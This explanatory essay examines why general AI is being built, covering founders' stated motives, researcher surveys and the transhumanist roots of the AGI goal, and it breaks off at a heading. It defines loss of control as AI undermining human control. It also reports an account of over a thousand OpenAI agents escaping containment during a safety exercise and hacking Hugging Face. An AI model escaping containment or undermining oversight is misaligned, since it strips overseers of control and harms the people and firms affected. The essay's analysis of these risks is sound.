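# Why general AI is being built: the wish to surpass human limits and the risk of losing control

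## What would it mean for a wish to surpass human limits to explain the building of general AI?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Most of the leading AI companies say they aim to build general AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building it, writes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and X.ai were founded with this goal, and that Meta and Microsoft later adopted a similar one.

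Leaders of companies building general AI often say it will cure diseases or lengthen life, and some look forward to minds greater than the human one. Sceptics suspect more ordinary motives, such as money, rivalry or curiosity. The dispute matters because hope, if it drives these leaders, may also affect how they see the risk of human extinction. Aguirre points out that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a statement that advanced AI poses this risk.

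### What the companies are trying to build

There is no agreed definition of general AI, and OpenAI alone has used at least two. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes that wording for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people.

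The same machine can count as general AI by one of these yardsticks but not by another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems are general AI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological tests, a ladder of capability levels or efficiency in learning new skills did not support it, and the result for the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another scorer might differ on details. The argument has continued with newer systems. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker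 Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

How the goal is worded bears on the motive for pursuing it. A system that outperforms people at paid work is, on its face, a commercial product, while a system smarter than humans is closer to what someone hoping to surpass human limits would want. OpenAI has described its goal in both ways, so we can't tell from the stated goal alone which of these its builders want.

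Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of it also vary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that published a call to prohibit superintelligence, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold of matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call general AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes the two ideas by treating breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The researchers who first took up the term AGI expected such AI to lead to superintelligence. One of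 them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". For people who expect this, general AI is a stage on the way to AI that exceeds humans.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", so that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down. This definition follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. They argue that for this to happen, AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the access to do harm. They call this active loss of control, as distinct from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens without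 any system resisting it.

Experts disagree about how likely all this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By September, Axios had reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that over a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face. An escape alone is not loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The definition also leaves open whether the outcome would be bad, so a person can expect humans to lose control and welcome it.

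### Which human limits?

Suppose a founder says she is building general AI to cure the disease that killed her father. The example is useful because most people would sympathise with her reason but would struggle to check it.

Taken at her word, the founder wants to cure a disease within a normal human lifespan. This is the old aim of medicine, and it barely counts as surpassing a human limit, because a cure would let more people reach an age that others already reach. She could want this and still be content that everyone dies by about a hundred.

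Radical life extension goes further, aiming to lengthen healthy life far beyond its present maximum, chiefly by stopping or reversing ageing. The founder might adopt this aim without noticing, because slowing ageing is one way to prevent her father's disease if it mostly affects old people. But her aim would have changed, since success would now lengthen human life for everyone, including people who were never ill.

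Someone who wishes to exceed or replace the human mind may want people to think better with the help of machines, or may want machines that think better than people and perhaps take their place. A superintelligent machine could itself fulfil this wish, whereas for someone who wants a cure, general AI is only a tool. Transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic human limits, includes both longer lives and greater minds, which is one reason commentators so often treat the two goals as one. Aguirre similarly groups different goals together when listing the "grand visions" of those who pursue superintelligence: cures for all diseases, the reversal of ageing, breakthroughs in energy and space travel, and superhuman planning.

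Evidence that a person has one of these wishes is only weak evidence that she has the others. A founder who funds cancer research may not want to live to 200, and one who does want that may still be horrified by the idea of machines replacing her grandchildren.

### Her reason, a good reason and the reason she gives

If the founder means what she says, her reason for building general AI is instrumental, because she wants the machine as a means to a cure. A final reason is a reason to do something for its own sake, and curiosity is often one. Someone with a final reason to build general AI wants the machine to exist, or wants to be the one who makes it, and would still want this if no patient ever benefited.

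Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two distinctions that people often conflate, one between ends and means and the other between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (1999) explains the traditional idea that a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties. Korsgaard and others hold that something can be valuable as an end without having intrinsic value. The founder may be an example. Defeating this disease may matter to her for its own sake, but because of whom it killed, which is something outside the disease. She might then be unmoved to hear that the same money could save more lives from malaria. This would not make her insincere, because her end would be more particular than "curing disease".

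Philosophers also distinguish a reason that favours an act, called a normative reason, from the reason that moved the person who did it, called a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, the prospect of curing diseases may be an excellent reason to build general AI without being the founder's reason. The founder may also sincerely be pursuing a cure that general AI will never deliver, just as Othello kills Desdemona because he sincerely believes in an infidelity that never took place. Critics can therefore show that the founder's plan will not work without showing that she is insincere, and her sincerity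 is not enough to show that she ought to go ahead.

Parfit (1997) describes a man who is about to jump into a canal and has not noticed that it is frozen. The ice gives him a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it. Similarly, if general AI is more dangerous than the founder believes, the extra danger gives her a reason not to build it, but cannot motivate her while she is unaware of it.

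Something a person never weighed can still explain what they did. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he murders her, but he deliberates about her supposed infidelity, not about his belief. The founder's grief, or a fear of death she has never admitted to herself, could likewise explain much of what she does without entering her deliberations. Asking her would not settle whether it does, so such a claim needs different evidence from a claim about her motivating reason.

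The reason the founder gives in public may not be the one she acts on. The Chancellor, too, would presumably talk about children's health in public. Aguirre says governments cite economic and scientific leadership in public while privately seeing general AI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. But public reasons need not be lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who runs the vacuum cleaner early in the morning. She may do it because she will have no time later, because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, or for both reasons. She can recognise both reasons and be moved by only one. The founder may likewise believe in the cure, want the money, and mention whichever suits the audience. When she says that a cure is *a* reason to build general AI, she may be telling the truth, but that doesn't settle whether it is the reason she builds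 it.

### Four tests of a claimed motive

Nobody can read a motive directly, but a claimed motive has consequences that outsiders can check.

Private evidence, such as old emails, diaries and testimony under oath, can help test public statements. The founder's story is more credible if she wrote to her partners about her father's illness years before she had an audience, and less so if she wrote mostly about beating a rival. But private messages can also mislead, because people write them to recruit, to flatter and to keep up their own spirits, and partners who share an aim may see no need to restate it.

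One test of the founder's stated motive is whether she spends money on laboratories, clinical trials and staff who know biology. But she can answer that general AI must come first and the cure will follow, in which case we would expect her to spend everything on computer chips. Even selling advertising fits her motive if the revenue pays for the chips. The test is more informative once she has to choose between a use of the technology that helps patients and one that earns more.

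Another test is whether the founder would accept a different means to the same end. Someone who wants only a cure should change course when a safer or quicker way to it appears. If a narrow AI system could find a treatment for her father's disease within five years, and she dropped general AI to join that project, her reason would be instrumental, as she said. If she found reasons to continue anyway, she would have another motive as well. Aguirre thinks this choice already exists. He argues that "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, could revolutionise medicine. The founder may sincerely disagree, and her refusal is evidence of another motive only if she believes the other route would work about as well. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to separating a wish for a cure from a wish to build general AI, but it is the hardest to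 run because people seldom face such a clear choice.

One test of whether the wish to surpass human limits explains the building of general AI is whether people without that wish act in the same way. A founder who has lost someone to a disease may sincerely hope that AI will cure it. But if a rival with no such loss and no interest in a longer life builds the same system at the same speed with similar funding, the founder's hope explains little, because the work would go on without it. The test may give a different result for earlier periods. Musser recalls that in the 1990s, when AI was out of favour, people who spoke of building real thinking machines risked being taken for cranks. Profit is a poor explanation for choosing that goal then, though a much better one now, so the wish can help explain how the goal was first set even if others later pursue it for different reasons.

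We have to ask these questions about each group separately, because founders, employees, investors and governments may want different things from general AI. According to Aguirre, companies want a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output, by automating the labour behind it, and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. The founder's story about her father may persuade a young biologist to join her, while her investors may have funded the company because of its revenue forecast. In that case, the hope helps to explain who came to work there and perhaps why the company exists, but not why it could spend so much.

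### How a hope can bear on the danger

Whatever the founder's motive explains about the effort, it may affect how she treats the risk of losing control, and it can do so in ways that call for quite different replies. A deliberately crude model helps to keep them apart. Let *p* be the probability that building general AI ends in loss of control, *L* the harm if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. A founder who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses goes ahead when

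(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that loss of control would be 20 times as bad as the cure would be good. She should then go ahead only if *p* is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Suppose also that the true value of *p* is 10%.

Hope may lead her to judge the danger less likely than it is. She wants the cure so much that she puts *p* at 2%, which is low enough to make going ahead seem worth the risk. She is making a mistake by her own standards, and better evidence about *p* would stop her.

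She may instead know that the risk is 10% and accept it for the chance of a cure. If she thinks losing control would be only 5 times as bad as the cure would be good, she will consider any risk below 1 in 6, about 17%, worth taking. More evidence about *p* will change her mind only if it raises her estimate above that threshold. People who disagree with her can dispute how much a cure is worth and whether she has the right to risk other people's lives as well as her own.

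Or she may not think losing control would be bad. If she thinks machines would run the world as well as humans do, *L* is zero, and she goes ahead at any probability of losing control short of certainty. If she thinks they would run it better, *L* is negative, and she goes ahead even if loss of control is certain. A wish to see the human mind exceeded or replaced can lead directly to this position. A wish for a cure is unlikely to, since patients generally also want a say in what happens to them afterwards. Bengio and colleagues list the belief that less human control would be desirable among the motives for which someone might direct an AI system to undermine human control. They add that nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether the people who have them could direct future systems in that way.

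## What do the builders say they want?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a story much like that of the founder who hopes to cure the disease that killed her father. Few other builders tell such a personal story, though most promise cures. Some also hope for much longer lives or a closer union of human minds and machines, and have invested in these goals. They give other reasons too, such as keeping general AI out of the wrong hands.

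### Cures

On a podcast in December 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would bring a cure for the common cold. Sanders (2026) reports this for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, alongside predictions of nanobots and a space elevator. The cure illustrates how powerful Altman expects AI to be, but it does little to explain why he is building it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believes it could "dramatically raise the quality of human life". He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He lists cures first among AI's benefits, ahead of faster economic growth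 and a renaissance of democracy.

Amodei's career fits this account. According to a July 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology, he was studying theoretical physics at Princeton when his father died in 2006, and he then switched to biology. Within four years, a new treatment had turned his father's illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei studied the retina and later the proteins around tumours, and came to think that biology was too complex for human researchers to understand unaided and that only AI could make up the difference. In 2014 he joined an AI team at the Chinese company Baidu.

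He changed fields long before he had a company to promote, so the change is better evidence of his motive than anything he has written as a chief executive. But the profile's account of why he took each later step relies mostly on what he and people close to him remember. He may also have had other motives. He told the newsletter that as a teenager he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth", and that interest alone could have led a young physicist to AI.

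Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has long presented disease as one of many problems that AI could help solve. In 2015 he told an audience at the Royal Society in London that DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that he spoke of building artificial scientists to deal with climate change, disease and poverty. In 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within about a decade.

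Hassabis's plan is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve "everything else", so his stated reason for building general AI is what it can be used for. But "everything else" covers so many goals that almost any research decision would be consistent with it. Someone who was mainly fascinated by intelligence could sincerely adopt the same plan and be in no hurry to reach the second step. Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that uses AI to design drugs. This is stronger evidence that he cares about the uses, because a person interested only in intelligence would have had no need to do it, though the chance to make money from drugs could also have been a motive.

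In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave their philanthropic organisation the goal of helping to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. Meta announced its pursuit of superintelligence years later. Zuckerberg took up the two goals separately, which shows that a builder can strongly want to cure disease without that wish having led him to general AI.

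### Longer lives

Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Altman had invested $180 million of his own money in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the human lifespan. Fortune (2025) later reported that he would also contribute to a planned $1 billion funding round, which would help pay for clinical trials of three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The first human trial began in December 2025, according to Contrary Research, and in May 2026 Altman was still the company's only angel investor, meaning an individual who puts personal money into a young company.

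Retro's aim of adding ten years to human life falls somewhere between medicine and radical life extension. Ten more years would not take most people past the present maximum lifespan. But the company hopes to gain those years by reversing ageing in cells, and if that worked, there is no obvious reason why the gain should stop at ten years.

The investment shows that Altman takes longer life seriously, and is stronger evidence of this than a speech, although he may also hope for a profit. It doesn't show that longer life is why he runs OpenAI. If anything, it suggests a separate interest, because he paid biologists to work on ageing without waiting for general AI. The two projects do overlap, since Retro partners with OpenAI.

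Amodei has made much larger claims. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that doubling the human lifespan was "not at all crazy" and that AI might achieve it in five to ten years, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He had set out the idea a few months earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which lists what AI might do for health if everything goes well, assuming it could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He begins with what doctors already try to do: preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, curing most genetic disease and preventing Alzheimer's.

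Amodei also looks forward to "biological freedom", meaning that people would fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. He suggests that lifespans could double to about 150. After that, medicine might lengthen life faster than people age, so most people alive today could live as long as they want, though he adds that this may not be biologically possible.

Amodei's argument for the doubling of lifespan is that life expectancy already rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and slowing ageing would take quite different treatments. The past rise therefore gives us little reason to expect another. But the argument does help show his motives. He treats curing disease and radically extending life as parts of the same humanitarian project, and he sees no reason for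 someone who wants the first to stop short of the second.

In the same essay he says he usually talks about risks instead, partly because he is put off by leaders of AI companies who talk as if their mission were to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also criticises pessimists who think about the risks of AI in a quasi-religious way. His warning is a little at odds with the hope that most people alive today might live for as long as they want. Amodei would presumably reply that he offers estimates that evidence could overturn, and that he says he expects to be wrong about the details.

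### Greater minds

Altman's views on machines that think better than people have changed over the years. In the December 2026 podcast, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for humans to control or understand. But he also said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found the need for limits hard to accept.

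In *The Merge*, written in 2017, Altman had proposed a different answer to the same worry. He wrote that unless humans destroy themselves first, they will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that this probably cannot be stopped. He expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict, so he thought the "best-case scenario" was probably for humans and machines to merge and be on one team. The merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might just become "really close friends with a chatbot". If the merge failed, humans might serve only to start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

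In this essay, Altman recommends merging mainly because he expects the alternative to be worse, although people often cite it as evidence that he wants to transcend humanity. Someone who reasons this way might give up the idea if there were a safer way to live with superhuman machines, and the limits Altman now favours may be one. Enthusiasm for greater minds is easier to find in *The Gentle Singularity*, which he wrote in June 2025, between that essay and his current support for limits. In it he looked forward to fast connections between brains and computers, and predicted that some people would "plug in" while many others carried on living much as before.

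He also co-founded Merge Labs to build such connections. The company raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* describes Merge Labs' aim as combining biological and artificial intelligence to improve human capabilities. TechInformed quotes OpenAI's more modest reason for investing, which is that brain-computer interfaces could give people "a more direct way to express intent".

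Neuralink, Musk's brain-interface company, fits the same two descriptions. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, describes its aim as letting people control devices with their minds, which for a paralysed patient restores an ability that other people already have. Musk has often described a larger purpose of joining human minds to AI so that people are not left behind. Like Altman in 2017, he presents merging as a response to a danger. When he founded xAI in 2023 to build general AI, he said its purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. This goal reflects curiosity, and the greater mind it requires need not be human.

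Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft to lead its AI work, both say they want superintelligence that leaves people in charge. In an open letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg proposed giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with using the technology centrally to automate all valuable work. In November 2025, Suleyman argued for a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people, with medicine as one of its main uses. Both men present superintelligence as a tool rather than a hope for changing human nature, although the tool would be more intelligent than its users.

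Amodei hopes to improve the human mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he expects AI to help cure most mental illness, and then to help healthy people with everyday problems such as anger or poor concentration. He would like moments of inspiration, compassion and beauty to make up more of people's lives, and thinks medicine could probably improve cognitive abilities across the board. He sets aside mind uploading, which means copying a human brain into software. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but unlikely in the five to ten years he is writing about.

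### Motives unrelated to human limits

Khatchadourian overheard the philosopher Nick Bostrom talking to Geoffrey Hinton at the Royal Society meeting where Hassabis described his two steps. Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, then worked at Google. He said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His words echoed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the atomic bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

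This is almost purely a final reason, since Hinton wanted the discovery even though he expected others to misuse it. It is also more believable than most statements of motive, because it did him no credit. Still, it was one remark at a social gathering. Hinton thought the danger was more than fifty years away, and he might have answered differently if he had expected the machine in ten. The remark also doesn't show that his colleagues felt the same. Aguirre, however, says in *Keep the Future Human* that curiosity drove most AI research until recently. He recalls that when researchers were asked what AI was for, they often gave a rather vague list of possible benefits, such as new medicines and new materials. These sound much like the "usual arguments" that Hinton declined to give.

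The companies were founded more out of mistrust. According to Big Technology, Musk decided to fund what became OpenAI because he was concerned that Google could come to control AI. Amodei, whose father's death may explain why he works on AI, later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that they wanted to build the technology in "absolutely the right way" and did not feel that OpenAI's leaders were taking safety seriously.

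Mistrust of this kind easily turns into a wish for control. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that the contest over general AI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring, from Tolkien's novels, stood for the idea of "being the one to control AGI" and, as PC Gamer noted, not for general AI itself. Altman's remedy is to share the technology widely. His account is useful evidence that the desire for control is real because he is so deeply involved in the contest, although he was describing a whole industry and did not say how strongly he felt that desire himself.

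Builders also appeal to ordinary prosperity. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s, which spared people from hauling water and washing clothes by hand. Such chores are limits of a sort, but ending them leaves people with the same lifespans and minds. Amodei has said that "powerful market forces" fundamentally drive the development of AI and that the basic technology seems inevitable. If he is right, AI would be built even without his own hopes for it, though they may have affected how Anthropic builds it.

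There are many other possible motives. The table below groups the main ones and lists what might draw a person with each motive away from building general AI.

| Motive | Examples | What might satisfy it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Livelihood | A salary, or simply needing a job | Similar pay for other work |
| Interest | An absorbing problem, or a wish to understand minds, including one's own | Another problem as deep, if there is one |
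| Standing | Prestige, glory, the company of admired colleagues | Another project that people admire as much |
| Rivalry and protection | Beating another company or country, or having a say in something that others will build anyway | An agreement that also holds back the rivals |
| Power | Control over other people, or a chance to remake society | Perhaps another route to power |
| Benefit to others | Cures, an end to scarcity | A safer route to the same benefits |
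| Escape from death | Living for ever, uploading one's mind, bringing back the dead | Success in slowing or reversing ageing, for some |
| New minds | A wish for beings greater than humans, or for something like a child | Probably nothing |
| Destruction | A belief that life holds too much suffering and should end | Nothing that others could accept |

Only some of these motives involve human limits, and one person may have several at once. Some people may hold none of them strongly, and work on general AI because their employer made it part of a pitch to investors. Counting how many people have each motive could also mislead. If most of a company's staff are there for the salary, but the few who make the breakthroughs are driven by curiosity, then curiosity explains more of the progress than a staff poll would suggest.

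### What larger groups of researchers say

Founders are few and unusual, so it helps to know what other researchers want. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 survey responses, collected in the summer of 2024, from researchers who had recently published papers on AI. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. When asked how governments should change their funding of AI research, they clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses.

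These answers suggest that the hope of improving people's health is widespread among researchers, and not just something chief executives say. But a researcher can want a government to fund medical AI without having gone into AI for the sake of medicine. O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about why their respondents work on AI, let alone on general AI. They also say that most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions, which are even weaker evidence of motive.

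O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether general AI is inevitable, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps people who think something will happen anyway see less reason to hold back, or perhaps people who are eager for it find it easier to believe it must come. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. A majority also thought the technology industry has too much influence on the priorities of AI research, so many researchers apparently don't think their own aims set its direction.

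The closest thing to a question about aims comes from a survey answered by only 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing general AI directly. This suggests that most AI researchers do not share the leading companies' goal, although the choice was rather loaded, because few people would admit to preferring an unacceptable balance. Someone who builds general AI and tries to do it carefully could honestly have chosen either answer. The answers also don't show whether the 23% wanted cures, fame or the pleasure of solving the problem.

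Both surveys are also better evidence about the field as a whole than about the companies building general AI. In the larger one, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and only 7.6% of those invited responded.

### Persuading staff, investors and critics

A sincere statement of purpose can also be meant to persuade. Amodei, for example, wrote in January 2026 that he had published his hopeful essay because he felt it was important to give people "something inspiring to fight for". In the essay itself, he said he had been wary of discussing the benefits of AI, since AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

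Observers have read Altman in the same way. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is sympathetic to his optimism, but describes his essay as meant "to inform and also persuade". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher, and finds that many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* attributes much of the billions he has raised to his rhetoric. These are the judgements of commentators, who have no special knowledge of his private motives. His emphasis has shifted, however. TechRadar noticed that a statement of principles he published in 2026 mentions general AI only in passing and talks about making AI widely available. Less than a year earlier, he had announced that "the takeoff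 has started". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to public anxiety.

Amodei also uses the story about his father to answer critics. He told it to Big Technology while complaining about people who call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down, and again in 2026 at the start of an essay that does call for slowing down. Both times, he was showing readers that he could warn about AI and still badly want its benefits. That doesn't make the story less true, but it helps explain why we hear it so often.

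Investors seem to have heard a different pitch, about efficiency. According to Big Technology, Amodei told them that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, and by July 2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion. He said investors "basically understand the concept of capital efficiency." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and one of Anthropic's first backers, recalled that there was essentially no data, so he based his decision on the people. He saw Amodei as a brilliant scientist who promised to hire other brilliant scientists. If the hope of curing disease helped Amodei hire them, it may have indirectly brought in money even from investors who never considered it.

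## Did transhumanist ideas set the goal of general AI?

Transhumanists were writing about merging with machines and living for centuries long before Altman and Amodei did. The people building general AI may have taken their goal from the transhumanists, or both groups may have had similar hopes. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that transhumanism and six related ideologies launched the effort to build general AI and still drive it. The history supports part of this claim. Transhumanists did not invent the goal, but they kept it alive when most researchers had dropped it, and they helped DeepMind find its first funding.

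### A goal older than the movement

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Their aim was already general. In a passage IBM quotes in its account of general AI, they conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" if someone described it precisely enough. Ten years later Herbert Simon, who had taken part in the project, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

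In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building it soon. Most later talk of superintelligence rests on this argument. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, complains that futurists have been peddling it since the 1960s.

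The organised transhumanist movement began only in the late 1980s, so it cannot have given these men their aim. The ideas are older than the movement. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Torres traces the underlying idea to the early twentieth century. But this is weak evidence that McCarthy or Good drew on such ideas. Curiosity about how minds work would explain the Dartmouth project at least as well.

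### The futurists who kept it alive

Progress was slow, and by the 1990s most AI researchers were working on narrower problems. A few well-known figures still expected machines to overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed such machines as humanity's heirs, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then a teenager. It also lists Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, drawing on Good, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and called its arrival the singularity. So some of the influence went from AI research to the futurists.

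In the early 1990s, the Extropians formed what Torres described to Tom Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), as the first organised modern transhumanist movement. They were libertarians who wanted to build advanced technology as quickly as possible, and their official reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Torres is a former transhumanist who worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil.

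According to Torres, transhumanists valued AI because a superintelligent machine could take over the work of re-engineering humanity. Some transhumanists also cared about the machines themselves. The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, declared its concern for the well-being of all sentience, including "artificial intellects". In a later survey, 70% of its members supported human rights for robots that think and feel like humans and pose no threat to them.

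The term "AGI" spread from the same circles. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". They later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

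The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a less exotic explanation of why the term caught on. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she said it appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else, and these researchers wanted to return to the field's original goal. The rejected title "Real AI" fits her account. But Goertzel was also a leading Cosmist, who hoped that humans would merge with technology and spread through the universe. His own motive may therefore have been transhumanist, even if many people who adopted his term only wanted to revive the field's earlier aim.

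### DeepMind's first investor

Legg later founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, when few investors would have considered a company whose stated purpose was general AI. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as summarised by the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. There they met Yudkowsky, who introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel backed the company. Thiel was also funding the conference, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

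Hassabis won Thiel over by talking about chess, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). At a party at Thiel's house, he explained that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. This is consistent with the story of the conference, because Hassabis gained access to Thiel through transhumanist connections and then impressed him with a subject unrelated to transhumanism.

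According to *Book review*, an account of the same biography on the forum LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few others believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone who mainly wanted the transhumanist future should have been pleased to see the project gain acceptance, so the objection that it was too mainstream sounds more like an investor's than a believer's. The price could have deterred either, since a believer can also run out of money he is willing to risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, invested in later rounds, but his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company. DeepMind remained short of money, and in 2014 Hassabis somewhat reluctantly sold it to Google, partly because he disliked spending his time on fundraising.

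### What Gebru and Torres argue

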